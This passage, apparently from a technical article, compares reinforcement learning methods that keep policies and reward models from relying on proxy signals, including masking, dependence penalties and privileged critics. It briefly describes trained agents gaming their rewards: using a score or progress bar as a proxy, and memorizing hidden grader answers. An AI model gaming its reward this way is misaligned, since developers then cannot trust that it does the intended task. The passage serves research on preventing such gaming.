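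Randomization makes a signal useless for fitting the data, whereas this penalty leaves it useful but discourages the model from using it. That difference matters when the list is wrong. Suppose a model should learn the reward y = x, where x has variance 1, but the list marks x as irrelevant. Masking x makes the task impossible. Under a penalty with c = 0.4 and ordinary squared error, the best weight on x is 0.9, because the better fit outweighs the penalty. If the list instead correctly marks x as relevant, and a nuisance s fits the data equally well, even a tiny penalty on s moves all the weight to x.

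Hwang and colleagues' simulations produced the same pattern. With correct masks, outright masking and *Masked IRL* both outperformed a model that received the instruction but no mask. Outright masking needed up to 33% more demonstrations to match *Masked IRL*, and the model without a mask needed 4.7 times as many. When the language model supplied the masks, outright masking performed poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, but *Masked IRL* still outperformed the model without a mask.

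The researchers suggest that the faulty masks removed inputs the model needed. A smaller test with six simple preferences only partly supports this. When the instructions were clear, the language model kept every relevant input, but 21% of the inputs it kept were irrelevant. When the instructions were vague, such as "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant inputs, and 47% of the inputs it kept were irrelevant. The language model may have missed more relevant inputs in the main simulations, which included more complicated preferences.

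On a physical robot, the researchers measured how much true reward was lost by using the learned reward to choose movements. Compared with the model without a mask, the loss was 59.4% lower with correct masks and 44.8% lower with the language model's masks.

The penalty applies only to inputs on the list. If a score is on the list but a progress bar is not, the model can avoid the penalty by using the progress bar. The method was tested on reward models, not policies. A policy trained on the improved reward could still learn to use the score as a clock or position marker, as the Amidar agent may have done.

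### Showing the signal only to the value estimator

Many reinforcement learning systems contain a critic (also called a value estimator), a network that predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. These systems subtract the critic's prediction from the reward, whereas GRPO subtracts a group average. The prediction can differ at each step. Developers discard the critic after training, so it can receive information that the final policy will never have.

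Pinto and colleagues gave their critic the exact positions and velocities in the simulator, while the policy saw only camera images. This policy succeeded in all 15 attempts on the physical arm, while a version whose critic also saw only images failed in all 15. But Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, point out that each image showed almost the whole workspace with nothing blocking the view. The experiment therefore shows that exact numbers make a critic easier to train, but it hardly tests what happens when the policy lacks important information.

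In that harder case, a critic that sees only the true state can bias the updates. Two agents at the same junction in a maze should expect different rewards if only one remembers where the exit is. According to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), Baisero and Amato corrected the bias by giving the critic the agent's history as well as the state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to any signal that depends on the state. In its experiments, carefully chosen signals could match or outperform the full state.

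Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Le Critique*. They gave critics the correct answer or, in one task, the model's other attempts at the same question and their rewards. This improved training reward over an ordinary critic in all four settings. The largest gain was in Sudoku, where the critic saw the solved grid. Without the solution, the critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a move is good. The models had only four billion parameters, and each setting had two or three runs.

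### What the critic may see

A critic can use information hidden from the policy without changing the average update if that information is independent of the policy's next action, given what the policy sees. Suppose a policy answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The gradient of the log probability with respect to the log-odds of "yes" is +0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no". If the critic's prediction b is the same in both cases, subtracting it from the reward changes the average update by 0.5 × 0.5b − 0.5 × 0.5b = 0. The prediction can depend on the correct answer because that answer was fixed before the policy chose.

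The cancellation fails if the critic receives information that the action affects. In the extreme case, a critic that is given the attempt's final score can predict the reward perfectly, so the advantage is always zero and the policy learns nothing. As Venkatraman and colleagues explain, the critic can be given a reference solution or a grading rubric, but not later feedback on the attempt it is evaluating. The self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues can use such feedback, but it changes the training objective to do so.

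### What still reaches the policy

A policy can still learn about the grader when the critic is permissible. The reward depends on the hidden answers, so a policy that trains repeatedly on the same problems can memorize those answers through its updates. A better critic may speed this up. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a small language model on 1,460 mathematics problems and showed the reference answers only to its critic. Training reward and accuracy on a separate mathematics competition both rose faster at first, but the competition accuracy peaked earlier and then declined, which is a sign of overfitting.

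Information can also reach the policy through the critic's errors. Many systems replace part of the final reward with the critic's own later predictions, with a parameter λ setting how much. At λ = 1 they use only the final reward, but at λ = 0.99 the final reward has a weight of about 0.004% in the update for the first word of a 1,000-word answer. Suppose the critic is given the correct answer, 42, and raises its prediction whenever "42" appears, even in irrelevant text. The update would then make the policy more likely to write "42" whether or not this improved the final result. Qi, Zhou and Lee adjust λ to the length of each answer, which in their main recipe keeps the final reward's weight at the first word near 8%.

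Pinto and colleagues also let the hidden state influence the policy more directly, by training a middle layer of the policy to predict the full hidden state from the images. This made training faster and more stable, and it is harmless when the hidden state is the position of a block. If the hidden state included a score, it would teach the policy to reconstruct the score from its proxies.

A critic also takes extra computation. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with methods whose critics saw hidden inputs, in more than 1,200 training runs. The critics helped most when each update used few attempts. With larger batches, GRPO often matched them, and in the language-model tasks it then needed less computation for similar results.

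### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the developer must know or have | Main cost | Protection against proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random masks, then a search | Separable inputs, and either a sound reward or an available expert | Trial runs or expert queries | Yes, if the proxies are separate inputs and relying on them lowers the search's score |
| Random dropout of one input | Which input is suspect | Little, but some dependence can remain | None |
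| Randomized signal | Which input to randomize, and that the task doesn't need it | All useful information in the signal | Only against proxies that are also randomized |
| Planning during use | A simulator and a sound learned reward | Simulated attempts before every action | Not tested separately |
| Penalty for dependence | A roughly correct list of irrelevant inputs | Extra calculations and a penalty strength to tune | Only against proxies on the list |
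| Privileged value estimator | Hidden information that the next action can't affect | Training a second network | None, because the policy can still use any proxy it sees |
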